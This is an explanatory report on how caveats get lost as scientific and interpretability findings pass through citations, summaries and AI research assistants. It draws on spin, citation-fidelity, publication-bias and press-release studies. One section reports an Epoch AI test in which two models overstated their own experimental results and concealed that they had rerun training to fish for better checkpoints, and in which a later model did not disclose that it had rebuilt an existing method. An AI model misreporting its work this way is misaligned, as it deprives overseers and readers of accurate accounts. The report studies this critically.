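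When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the 22 models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. The models then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. In an earlier experiment, cancer experts rated the treatment 0.71 points higher when they read the version with spin. All 22 models showed a bigger difference, including those that were good at spotting spin.

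The effect carried over into summaries for the public. Yun and colleagues had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, and three models rated the treatment from those rewrites alone. Their scores were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. However, spin affects the rating models too, and the size of the gap depended more on which model rated the summary than on which wrote it. People reading the same summaries might be less impressed. Some difference in the ratings was also justified, because the versions without spin sometimes included unfavourable results that the originals had left out.

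Yun and colleagues also found that suitable prompts can reduce the effect. Models that can recognise spin don't appear to use that ability unless asked.

### Models that add hedges

The newest evidence partly suggests the opposite. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, and asked them to revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review. The study then counted qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that".

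OpenAI's models added clearly more unsupported qualifications from GPT-5.5 onwards. In paragraphs analysing results, the original text had 0.04 per hundred words and GPT-6-astra's had 1.30. GPT-6-astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%, while no other model retracted more than 1%. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no unsupported qualifications.

Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the retractions were justified, because the authors had overstated a claim or an explanation. A careful reader would have learned nothing new from most of the added qualifications.

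Whether the models added unsupported qualifications depended on the request. None did when Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it did when they mentioned peer review. This shows that overconfidence isn't a fixed property of language models, though the task was revision, so GPT-6-astra might not write cautious summaries. The result also fits the earlier one in which GPT-5.4 weakened more claims than it strengthened.

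Hedging in machine-learning abstracts has fallen since ChatGPT's release, and Jang and colleagues suspected that models were removing hedges as they polished drafts. They also found that the phrase "existing methods often" appeared 10.3 times as frequently in the later abstracts, when the larger number of papers would account for a rise of only 1.68 times. Stock phrases would be expected to spread suddenly if many authors were using the same few tools. The increases in certainty found when models rephrased abstracts make the suspicion more plausible, though the abstracts in that test came from the life, health and earth sciences. If authors now start asking newer GPT models to prepare their papers for review, hedging could rise again even if the authors are no more careful than before.

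### Interpretability papers

None of these experiments used interpretability papers, and I found none that did. The closest material is the computer science paragraphs in Liao and colleagues' experiment, which tested revision rather than summarisation.

The existing measures would also need changes for interpretability, where the present tense is often accurate because a trained model's weights stay fixed. If removing an attention head from GPT-2 Small lowered its accuracy on certain prompts in 2022, the same experiment will lower it today. A summary is more likely to overgeneralise by leaving out the name of the model. A judge that compares how confident two sentences sound could also miss a change from "is decodable from" to "encodes".

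Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads would be a good first test case because it grades the evidence for each claim separately for small and large models. Someone could ask several current models to summarise the paper and check whether each summary keeps "might", limits the causal evidence to small models and explains what the paper means by in-context learning. The abstract contains all three, so any omission would come from the model doing the summarising.

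## Do AI research assistants report their sources faithfully?

An AI research assistant is a language model that searches for pages or papers and writes an answer with citations. Deep-research agents run many searches to produce a report of several pages. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) audited ten models with search tools and found that only about three in five citations fully supported the text they accompanied. Most of the others led to a page that didn't contain the claim, which is a serious fault but a different one from hardening.

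### Where a qualifier can drop out

Suppose someone asks an assistant what explains in-context learning in large language models. A good assistant would say that induction heads "might" account for most of it, and that the evidence for large models is correlational. An assistant can omit either qualification at several steps.

An AI research assistant first turns the question into search queries. A query that contains the strong version of the claim, such as "induction heads cause in-context learning", tends to favour papers that repeat the claim over papers that test it in different words. The assistant then picks a few results by their titles and snippets. A title that states an answer may look more relevant than one that only names a topic.

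An AI research assistant may get only a paper's abstract, because the full text is behind a paywall, or only the passages that best match the query. In Olsson and colleagues' paper, the heading that calls induction heads "the mechanism" matches the question much better than the table that grades the evidence.

In larger systems, the model that writes the report may never see the papers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines agents in which a planner makes a plan, researcher models each write a one-page note, and a writer produces the report. The writer also has a list of sources and may take information from their titles alone. If a note omits that the causal evidence came from small models, the writer may be unable to restore that detail. The study's annotators checked sentences in the report against the plan, the notes and the list, so a sentence could pass and still claim more than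 the paper does.

The writing itself adds risks. Models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they reword it. The writer may also merge findings from different sources. If one paper used a probe and another an ablation, "studies show that these heads drive the behaviour" wrongly implies that the probe showed what only the ablation did. Each note also has its own reference numbers, so the writer has to renumber them and may cite the wrong paper for an accurate sentence.

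### Three faults in a citation

| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is invented | A 2023 paper called "Induction Heads Cause In-Context Learning", which nobody wrote | Look for the paper |
| The reference is real but doesn't support the claim | Meng and colleagues' paper on editing facts, cited for a claim about induction heads | Search the paper for the claim |
| The reference is real but supports a weaker claim | Olsson and colleagues, cited for the claim that induction heads "are" the main mechanism in large models | Compare the wording with the evidence |

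Only the fault in the last row is hardening. It is also the hardest to notice, because the paper exists and discusses the claim.

Invented references are the easiest to check by machine. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) estimate in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. A dead link doesn't prove that a model invented the source, though. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 linked to a US government climate assessment whose website had closed in 2025.

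### Grading 761,495 citations

Seo and colleagues took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, question-and-answer sites on subjects from medicine and physics to bicycles. They put every question to ten models from five companies and collected 1.27 million citations. They were able to download the cited page for 63% of these, and 761,495 remained after they removed unusable ones, such as fragments of code. The language model GPT-4o-mini then compared each citing passage with the cited page and assigned it one of five levels.

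| Level | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes the claim with less certainty, scope or generality | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but the claim belongs to another context | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The page doesn't contain the claim | 24.5% |

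"Fabricated" here refers to the claim, not the reference. All the pages were real.

"Amplified" comes closest to hardening. Among pages that make the claim (the top two levels), the assistants amplified it in about one case in ten. The judge was meant to count claims that had lost a word like "may" or "preliminary", and narrow findings stated as broad ones. But it was also meant to count claims with an added detail, such as a specific number, so some of the 7.1% is a different fault. It had to choose "supported" if a change was only cosmetic, so it may not have counted some stronger verbs. The judge agreed well with the majority of three human annotators on a sample of 200 citations (Cohen's kappa was 0.86), but the sample included only 20 that the researchers had picked as examples of amplification.

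The label "fabricated" can also be too harsh. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge chose "fabricated" because the figure isn't on the page. But the page gives estimates of 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections, which imply a survival rate of 99.4%.

Seo and colleagues' main figure, a fidelity failure rate of 30.6%, counts only citations rated "misattributed" or "fabricated". It leaves out every amplified citation, so it doesn't measure how often claims harden. Their abstract says that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources", but the judge's instructions used "distorted" only for the three middle levels, which make up 14.3%.

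For one model, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, 96% of answers had at least one citation with a failure of any kind, including an unsuitable source. The abstract also presents this figure as "up to 96%" of "users" encountering at least one structurally misleading citation, although the study had no users.

### Differences between models

The fidelity failure rate varied from 12.3% to 44.9%. Seo and colleagues also recorded how often each model cited a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical claim.

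| Model | Fidelity failures | Unsuitable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% |

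The models that reported their sources most faithfully tended to choose worse sources. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions, but often cited those pages for claims they didn't contain.

Seo and colleagues attribute 88% of the variance in fidelity to differences between companies. Some of that may come from how they collected the text. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity (which makes Sonar), they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which they acknowledge can include text the source was never meant to support. For Claude, they used the "cited_text" field that Anthropic's software returns with each citation. In their one full example from Claude, this text matches a passage on the cited page almost word for word. If the field usually holds a quotation from the page and not Claude's own sentence, the judge was mostly comparing the page with itself, and Claude's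 low failure rate is weak evidence of how faithfully it writes.

The method can't explain every difference between the models. Sonar Reasoning Pro had about half Sonar's failure rate, although both come from Perplexity and Seo and colleagues treated them the same way. That suggests reasoning before answering can help, but reasoning made no such difference for Grok. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones.

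### Scientific questions

*Verified Misguidance* is weak evidence about how faithfully AI research assistants report scientific papers. Only 8.8% of the citations were to peer-reviewed research. The study also lost almost 120,000 citations in file types its crawler did not support, mainly PDFs, the format of most papers.

Results on more specialised questions vary widely. Rao and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Seo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kevin Wu and colleagues, in which up to 90% of medical answers lacked full support from their sources.

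These results may conflict less than they seem, because one counts citations and the other counts whole answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations in *Verified Misguidance*, but it gave nearly 13 per answer, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one failure. Neither the benchmark's range nor the medical figure distinguishes claims that are absent from the source from claims that the source makes more cautiously, so they can't show how often research assistants state scientific findings more confidently than their sources do.

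*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) gives a reason such errors are hard to trace. Deep-research agents may log what they search and read, but the log often doesn't record which source supports each claim, or how. Someone who suspects that a qualifier is missing therefore has to go back through the papers.

### Overstated write-ups of a model's own experiments

Models now also run experiments and write up the results, so overstatement can enter before anyone cites the work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Human researchers had developed SDPO recently, and neither model had seen it.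 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved none.

The write-ups gave a better impression than the transcripts. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Suppose a method has no effect, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of ten will show a gain of about 1.5 points. The transcripts show that both models knew repeating runs would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

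Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little, closely followed existing work, or both. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A reader looking for missing hedges might therefore find nothing wrong, and an author who quoted the results would repeat the overstatement.

Epoch AI later tested GPT-6 Astra, which had probably learned about SDPO in training. The model got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not say so. The same model added many unsupported qualifications when Liao and colleagues asked it to prepare paragraphs for peer review. A model that words its claims cautiously in one setting can still leave out where a result came from in another.

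These are early results from a single task. Epoch AI could find the problems because its researchers had the transcripts, which readers of a finished paper usually don't have.

### More papers and machine-written surveys

The preprint server arXiv, where AI researchers usually post their papers first, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that it received 40,363 in September 2026 and that AI tools are helping to drive the increase. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a "stopgap". Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years.

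Researchers' reading time has not grown to match. In 2024, a researcher might have had time to read 20 of the 100 new papers on a topic each month. If the topic has grown as fast as the AI category, more than 600 now appear each month, and the same 20 are about one in thirty. The researcher can ignore the rest or learn about them from abstracts, surveys and AI assistants. Using an assistant is sensible, since it might find a failed replication that the researcher would otherwise have missed, but the researcher then depends on the assistant's wording for most of the field.

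Some of the surveys are machine-written too. In late 2025 arXiv began requiring computer science review articles to pass peer review before posting, amid what The Decoder called a flood of AI-generated ones. This suggests that many were submitted, but doesn't show how accurate they were. If a model amplified claims at the rate in *Verified Misguidance*, a survey with 150 citations would contain about 11 amplified claims. The true number could be quite different, because that rate comes mostly from web pages and everyday questions, and a careful author would correct some of the errors.

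In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts approved of the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. An invented reference might count as incontrovertible evidence, but a missing "may" almost never could, because human authors also drop hedges. Surveys that drop hedges are therefore likely to stay online, where AI research assistants can find and cite them.

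## How do overstated findings change what alignment researchers believe?

An overstated finding does harm only if someone believes it, and specialists may discount strong wording or skip the abstract and check the data. Medical researchers have tested how well specialists resist overstatement, and others have modelled how a community can come to accept a false claim. There is much less evidence about alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

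### Does strong wording persuade experts?

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested 300 clinicians who had run trials, published them or reviewed grant applications. Each read one of the cancer abstracts that Yun and colleagues later gave to language models. Half, chosen at random, read an original with spin, and the other half read a version the researchers had rewritten without it. They then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

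The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, but it wrongly describes the researchers as adding spin when they had removed it. The difference of 0.71 points has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could range from negligible to fairly large.

The clinicians rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), yet still had a higher opinion of the treatments. They were also more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3), so an overstated abstract may lead some readers to the paper that would correct it.

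Some of the effect may have arisen because the originals left out unfavourable results. A Japanese trial with 567 primary care doctors largely removed that problem by adding the main result to any abstract that lacked it, so the doctors could compare it with the conclusion. An overstated conclusion then made no significant difference to how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was. The doctors differed from the cancer clinicians in other ways too, but the two trials together suggest that strong wording persuades experts mostly when they can't see the data, as is usually the case when they read a citing sentence or a chatbot's summary.

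Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the Japanese trial in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* to find out which doctors noticed the overstatement. In the table, a validity score below 5 out of 10 counts as a rejection.

| | Rejected an overstated conclusion | Rejected a sound conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Had led clinical research | 71 of 106 (67%) | 47 of 94 (50%) |
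| Had not led clinical research | 88 of 180 (49%) | 75 of 187 (40%) |

Doctors who had led research were better at distinguishing the two kinds of conclusion, with a gap of 17 percentage points compared with 9 for other doctors, but they were also more suspicious overall. If interpretability specialists behave the same way, they will resist some overstated claims but also undervalue some well-supported ones, which is unfair to authors who word their abstracts carefully.

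Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge abstracts of machine-learning papers. Some were the authors' originals, some were originals edited by the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, and the rest were written by the model from the full paper. About half of the participants had to guess which was which. They guessed correctly for 35 of 98 abstracts, about what chance would give, and recognised only 3 of the 33 that the model had written alone. So a reader who knows that models tend to drop hedges still can't tell which abstracts to be wary of.

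The abstract of *LLM or Human?* states that readers rated model-edited abstracts more favourably than the others. Participants chose them most often, 45% of the time, but the preference came from those who knew which abstracts the model had edited. Those who had to guess the authorship showed no significant preference. Akpinar and colleagues didn't vary how certain the abstracts sounded, so their study doesn't show whether removing a "may" makes an expert more confident in a finding.

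### Counting one paper five times

A reader can become too confident without reading a single overstated sentence, by treating repetition as new evidence. The standard way to update a belief is to express it as odds and multiply by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an alignment researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain direction in a model's activations controls whether the model deceives its users. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A paper then reports a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the odds to 1.29 and the probability to 56%.

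Suppose a researcher reads a paper, then sees its result repeated in a blog post, a survey, the introduction to another paper and a chatbot's summary. None of these four adds any data, but the researcher treats each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

| After reading | Researcher's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30% |
| The original paper | 56% | 56% |
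| One repetition | 72% | 56% |
| Two repetitions | 84% | 56% |
| Three repetitions | 91% | 56% |
| Four repetitions | 95% | 56% |

At 56%, the researcher would presumably want more experiments before using that direction to monitor a deployed model, but at 95% they might seem like a waste of time.

Real citations often provide a little evidence for a finding. If the four authors had each checked the paper's methods and found them sound, each citation might deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would bring the correct belief to 65%. If one of them had run a new experiment with a ratio of 2, it would be 72%. But the citing sentence may look the same in all of these cases.

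Restating a tentative finding as a confident claim causes a separate error, because it makes the original evidence look stronger. A reader who mistakes a probing result for an intervention might give the paper a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 3, and would then be 79% confident in the claim before seeing it repeated elsewhere.

### When following others is reasonable

A community can become overconfident even when everyone in it reasons well and avoids mistakes such as double counting. This can happen in an information cascade, and Greenberg suspected that one was behind the belief about muscle disease.

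Suppose researchers judge a claim one after another. Each has private evidence that is correct two times in three, and can see what earlier researchers concluded, but not why. If the first two accept the claim, the third should too, even if their own evidence points against it, because two judgements outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, so they and everyone after them should also accept the claim, and a hundred researchers may end up agreeing on the basis of two people's evidence.

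If researchers use their own evidence to break ties, this process settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. A vote among a hundred researchers who each used only their own evidence would almost never be wrong.

A cascade requires people to see conclusions without the reasons for them, as researchers do when they read only the sentences that cite an interpretability paper. Someone who reads the full paper can see the reasons, and can often rerun the experiment if the model is public. Cascades are easier to reverse than beliefs based on double counting. People who realise that a consensus depends on very little evidence should abandon it after one good experiment contradicts it, but a researcher who has become 95% confident by double counting will probably want several.

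### How false claims become accepted facts

Even a researcher who reads every paper and counts each one once can reach wrong conclusions, because published results are a biased sample of all results. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this bias affects a community's beliefs.

In one model of how claims become accepted as fact, researchers test a claim one experiment at a time. A false claim gives a positive result with probability α, and a true claim gives a negative one with probability β. Researchers publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers don't know that any results are missing, and update their belief after each publication. Once belief passes a high threshold, such as 99.9%, the community accepts the claim as fact and stops testing it. If belief falls below a low threshold,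 the community rejects the claim.

A published positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by (1 − β)/α, where α is the false positive rate and β is the false negative rate. A negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 40%, these factors are 12 and about 0.42, so it takes three negative results to cancel one positive.

Suppose researchers test a false claim 100 times, get the expected 5 positive and 95 negative results, and publish all 5 positives. If they also publish all 95 negatives, readers will be almost certain the claim is false. If they publish 20 negatives, the odds readers give the claim still fall to less than a hundredth of what they were. But if they publish only 10, those odds rise about 44-fold. Every paper is honest and readers calculate the odds correctly, but if researchers keep publishing so few of their negative results, more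 experiments will make readers more confident in the false claim.

Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and strict standards of evidence, a community will probably accept a false claim unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. This threshold is fairly sharp. True claims are not at risk, because publication bias favours positive results. To show that real rates can be below the threshold, they cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 appeared in journals as positive results. Of 24 negative trials, only three appeared as negative results, and five more appeared as positive ones.

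Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim may not help. If the average published result pushes belief in the wrong direction, waiting for more results pushes it further that way. When false positives are common, stricter standards can even make the community more likely to accept a false claim.

Nissen and colleagues' model doesn't include hedges, but in one extension the actual rate of false positives is higher than readers think, as happens when researchers try many analyses and report the best one. When the actual rate was 25% and readers assumed 5%, communities sometimes accepted false claims even when researchers published every negative result. More confident wording would have a similar effect if it led readers to think a test was more rigorous than it was.

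Journals may reject a negative result about an obscure claim but welcome one that contradicts a popular belief. In evolutionary ecology, for example, the first papers on whether symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates all reported a strong link, and negative findings became more common once the idea was established. Nissen and colleagues modelled this effect by making negative results easier to publish as belief in a claim grew, and found that communities accepted far fewer false claims.

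Interpretability seems to fit this pattern, since researchers have published direct tests of several of its best-known claims. The early stage is harder to assess. Researchers could use regulators' records to count unpublished antidepressant trials, but nobody has to register a search for a circuit, so there may be no record of a search that finds nothing.

### Can researchers share results too quickly?

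*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that sharing more information can make a community less reliable. The model, which two economists had proposed, can be explained with doctors choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better so far, and sees the results of the colleagues they are in touch with.

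Suppose the first few patients on a better new treatment happen to do badly. If every doctor sees those results, they may all return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the data that would reveal the mistake. If each doctor hears from only a few others, some will miss the bad news and keep using the new treatment until its advantage becomes clear. However, less connected communities take longer to agree.

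Later work has narrowed the result. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg explaining that the effect arises only for "hard" problems, where the better option is difficult to identify. Other philosophers of science have varied the model's assumptions and concluded that telling researchers to communicate less would be bad advice.

Alignment research somewhat resembles a densely connected community, since results can spread through forums within days. But everyone in Zollman's model passes on results accurately, so the model doesn't cover lost hedges. It is also mainly about giving up on a good option too early, so in interpretability its warning applies to disappointing results at least as much as to exciting ones. If every team had stopped working on sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind reported poor results in 2025, nobody would have found out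 whether the autoencoders were useful for other tasks.

### Does a refutation reduce citations?

Publishing a negative result corrects the record only if people notice it. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. This gap didn't change significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed findings, only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure.

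Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a larger sample. They followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, and estimated how many citations each would have received without the failure. Average citations fell from 24.1 a year to 20.8, a drop of 14%, and the effect grew over time. They had no comparison group of papers that replicated, so some of the decline could have other causes, such as wider criticism of psychology's older methods.

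Two other papers found no such correction. Coupé and Reed (2023), in *Do Replications Make a Difference?*, matched 204 replicated studies with similar ones that nobody had tried to replicate. Their preferred estimates suggest that studies that failed to replicate received more citations than those with positive or mixed results. With looser matching, they found a citation penalty for failure, but it was small and not statistically significant. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined critical comments on papers in the *American Economic Review*. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and even comments that identified serious problems had no effect on citations of the original papers.

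The most favourable of these estimates is therefore a 14% drop. Claims in interpretability papers can persist in the same way. All the firm restatements of the claim about where GPT models store facts, for example, came at least two years after Hase and colleagues tested it.

Citations are a poor guide to what specialists believe. Before the replication projects reported their results, experts bet on which findings would hold up, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that they predicted well. Papers the experts doubted had more citations than papers they trusted. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* describes a survey in which many scientists said they had lost confidence in one of their own findings, though such doubts rarely become public. Specialists may therefore know that a finding is weak while published papers still present it as solid.

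### What this implies for alignment researchers

It is plausible that the loss of hedges in citations and summaries has changed what alignment researchers believe, but this is an inference from other fields. None of these experiments, models or citation counts measured alignment researchers' beliefs.

The nearest thing to direct evidence is Yin and Steinhardt's remark that the few-shot version of the induction-head claim was the "prevailing view". If they were right, a claim that began as tentative had become a common belief among specialists. But they were reporting their impression, not survey results, and authors have some incentive to describe the view they are challenging as popular.

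Google DeepMind, however, decided to do less research on sparse autoencoders because of its own team's tests. This suggests that specialists respond to experiments, but it doesn't show whether overstated claims had first made them too hopeful. Critics on forums have also objected to misleading feature names and to confusion about what counts as an induction head. These posts show that some readers notice overstatement, but the people who write them are probably more alert to it than most.

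Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether stronger wording changes what alignment specialists believe. They could give each specialist one of two versions of an interpretability abstract, one with "is decodable from" and the other with "encodes", and ask how likely it is that erasing the direction described would change the model's behaviour. If the answers differed, they could show everyone the full paper and see whether the difference disappeared.

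There are good reasons not to be too alarmed by overstated findings. The field is small, and many people who cite a paper can ask its authors what they meant, sometimes in public under a forum post. Many experiments use small public models, so a doubtful colleague can rerun them. Researchers have also published negative results about several famous claims, and Nissen and colleagues' model suggests that a community needs such results. Some researchers who cited the induction-head claim kept its hedge, so they had probably read the original carefully.

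These protections are strongest for famous claims and people who work on the same problem. An obscure claim may never draw criticism. Alignment researchers who evaluate models or write about governance may know interpretability mainly from surveys and talks. Medical specialists also take shortcuts. Yun and colleagues cite research in which clinicians were 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article.

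Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists tend to generalise automatically, without first deciding whether the evidence justifies it. If so, an expert could read "in GPT-2 Small" in the original paper and still conclude that the finding applies to language models in general.

### Who depends on summaries

*Testimonial Norms* models scientists who sometimes misunderstand one another. In the model, insular communities, where people mostly talk to experts in their own field, make discoveries faster but spread the results less accurately. If interpretability works like this, people outside the field could hold overstated beliefs even when its specialists hold sensible ones.

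Among researchers, newcomers are probably the most likely to be misled by overstated findings. They usually start with surveys and introductory posts, and they haven't yet learned which claims specialists privately doubt. Someone who chooses a first project assuming that a mechanism is settled may lose months before finding out that it isn't.

Funders and policymakers seldom have time to read the papers, and people without research training may be easier to sway than experts. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron and colleagues found that spin raised patients' and caregivers' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the cancer clinicians. The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts. Funders may also learn about the evidence from applicants, and an interpretability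 team applying for funding has the same reasons as Greenberg's grant applicants to describe its earlier findings as established.

AI agents increasingly search, read and summarise the literature. Spin swayed the models that Yun and colleagues tested more than it swayed the clinicians, though newer models may do better.

AI agents could also make double counting worse. An agent that finds ten pages repeating one paper's claim may report that ten sources support it, unless it traces them back to the same experiment. A user who asks several agents may get the same answer from all of them, because they have read the same pages and may be copies of the same model. Their agreement would add little to the evidence from the original paper, but the user could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

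## What keeps a claim as strong as its evidence?

Nobody has run a trial of a remedy for overstated interpretability claims. The closest evidence comes from health research, where a group at Cardiff University has tracked claims from scientific papers through press releases into the news.

### Putting the limits inside the claim

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial on 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for an observational study. For others, they suggested a separate caveat, for example that an observational study could not show that wine had caused the cancer. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant synonym. The press offices could refuse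 any suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories.

Among news stories about observational studies, 64% made a cautious main claim when the press release had done so, compared with 34% when the release had overstated it. When the release included a separate caveat, only 20% of stories did too, though almost no story had one otherwise. These figures group the releases by their final wording, not by random assignment, so other differences between press offices could explain part of the pattern. But writers plausibly keep a limit more often when it is part of the claim, because a separate sentence is easy to leave out in a hurry.

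Interpretability researchers can put the model, the task and the success rate in the same sentence as the finding. They also need to choose a verb that fits the method.

Suppose a team makes a model refuse requests by changing its activations, then writes, "We identify the mechanism by which language models refuse requests." Each row of the table fixes one problem with that sentence.

| Problem | Rewritten sentence |
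|---|---|
| The team only added a direction to the activations | "Adding a direction at layer 14 makes language models refuse requests." |
| It tested one model | "Adding a direction at layer 14 makes a 7-billion-weight chat model refuse requests." |
| It used one kind of request | "Adding a direction at layer 14 makes a 7-billion-weight chat model refuse harmless requests for recipes." |
| The reader can't tell how often it works | "Adding a direction at layer 14 makes a 7-billion-weight chat model refuse 84% of harmless requests for recipes, up from 2%." |
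| The reader may assume that the model normally uses this direction | The same sentence, followed by "we did not test whether it uses this direction to refuse harmful requests." |

The final version makes a far more limited claim than the original without using "may" or "suggests". It is also 24 words longer, about a seventh of the length of an average machine-learning abstract. An author short of space could drop the last clause, and the sentence would still be accurate.

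Joshi and colleagues' *Position* paper offers a checklist that authors can fill in before they write. It covers what they measured, the causal rungs of their method and their claim, which alternative explanations they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the finding stops applying. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they should use a weaker verb or run another experiment. The refusal team could test whether the direction works on other kinds of prompt and whether it changes anything besides refusals.

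### Does caution cost attention?

Limiting a claim carefully may not reduce the attention it gets, though authors may worry that it will. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. A third of the releases about correlational studies made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Of these exaggerated releases, 57% reached the news, compared with 50% of the other releases about correlational studies, a difference that could be due to chance.

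Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, added 534 releases from leading journals. In the combined data, 63% of releases that put a caveat on a causal claim got coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. They fairly conclude that there is no evidence that exaggeration attracts news, but their data can't rule it out. Among the journal releases, 66% of those with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 49% of the rest (95% interval for the difference: −1 to 35 percentage points).

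Later results are mostly reassuring. Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the university study with newer releases in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019). They found almost identical coverage for exaggerated and accurate causal claims (57% and 56%), but they also cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

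The randomised comparison in Adams and colleagues' trial found no loss of coverage either. Releases with and without suggested changes to their claims got coverage equally often (55%), and suggesting a caveat made no significant difference (53% with the suggestion and 56% without). But many press offices had already written cautious drafts, so the groups had fairly similar wording. The main claim matched the evidence in 91% of releases whose wording the researchers had tried to improve, and in 82% of the rest. Because this difference was so small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate loss of coverage from cautious wording.

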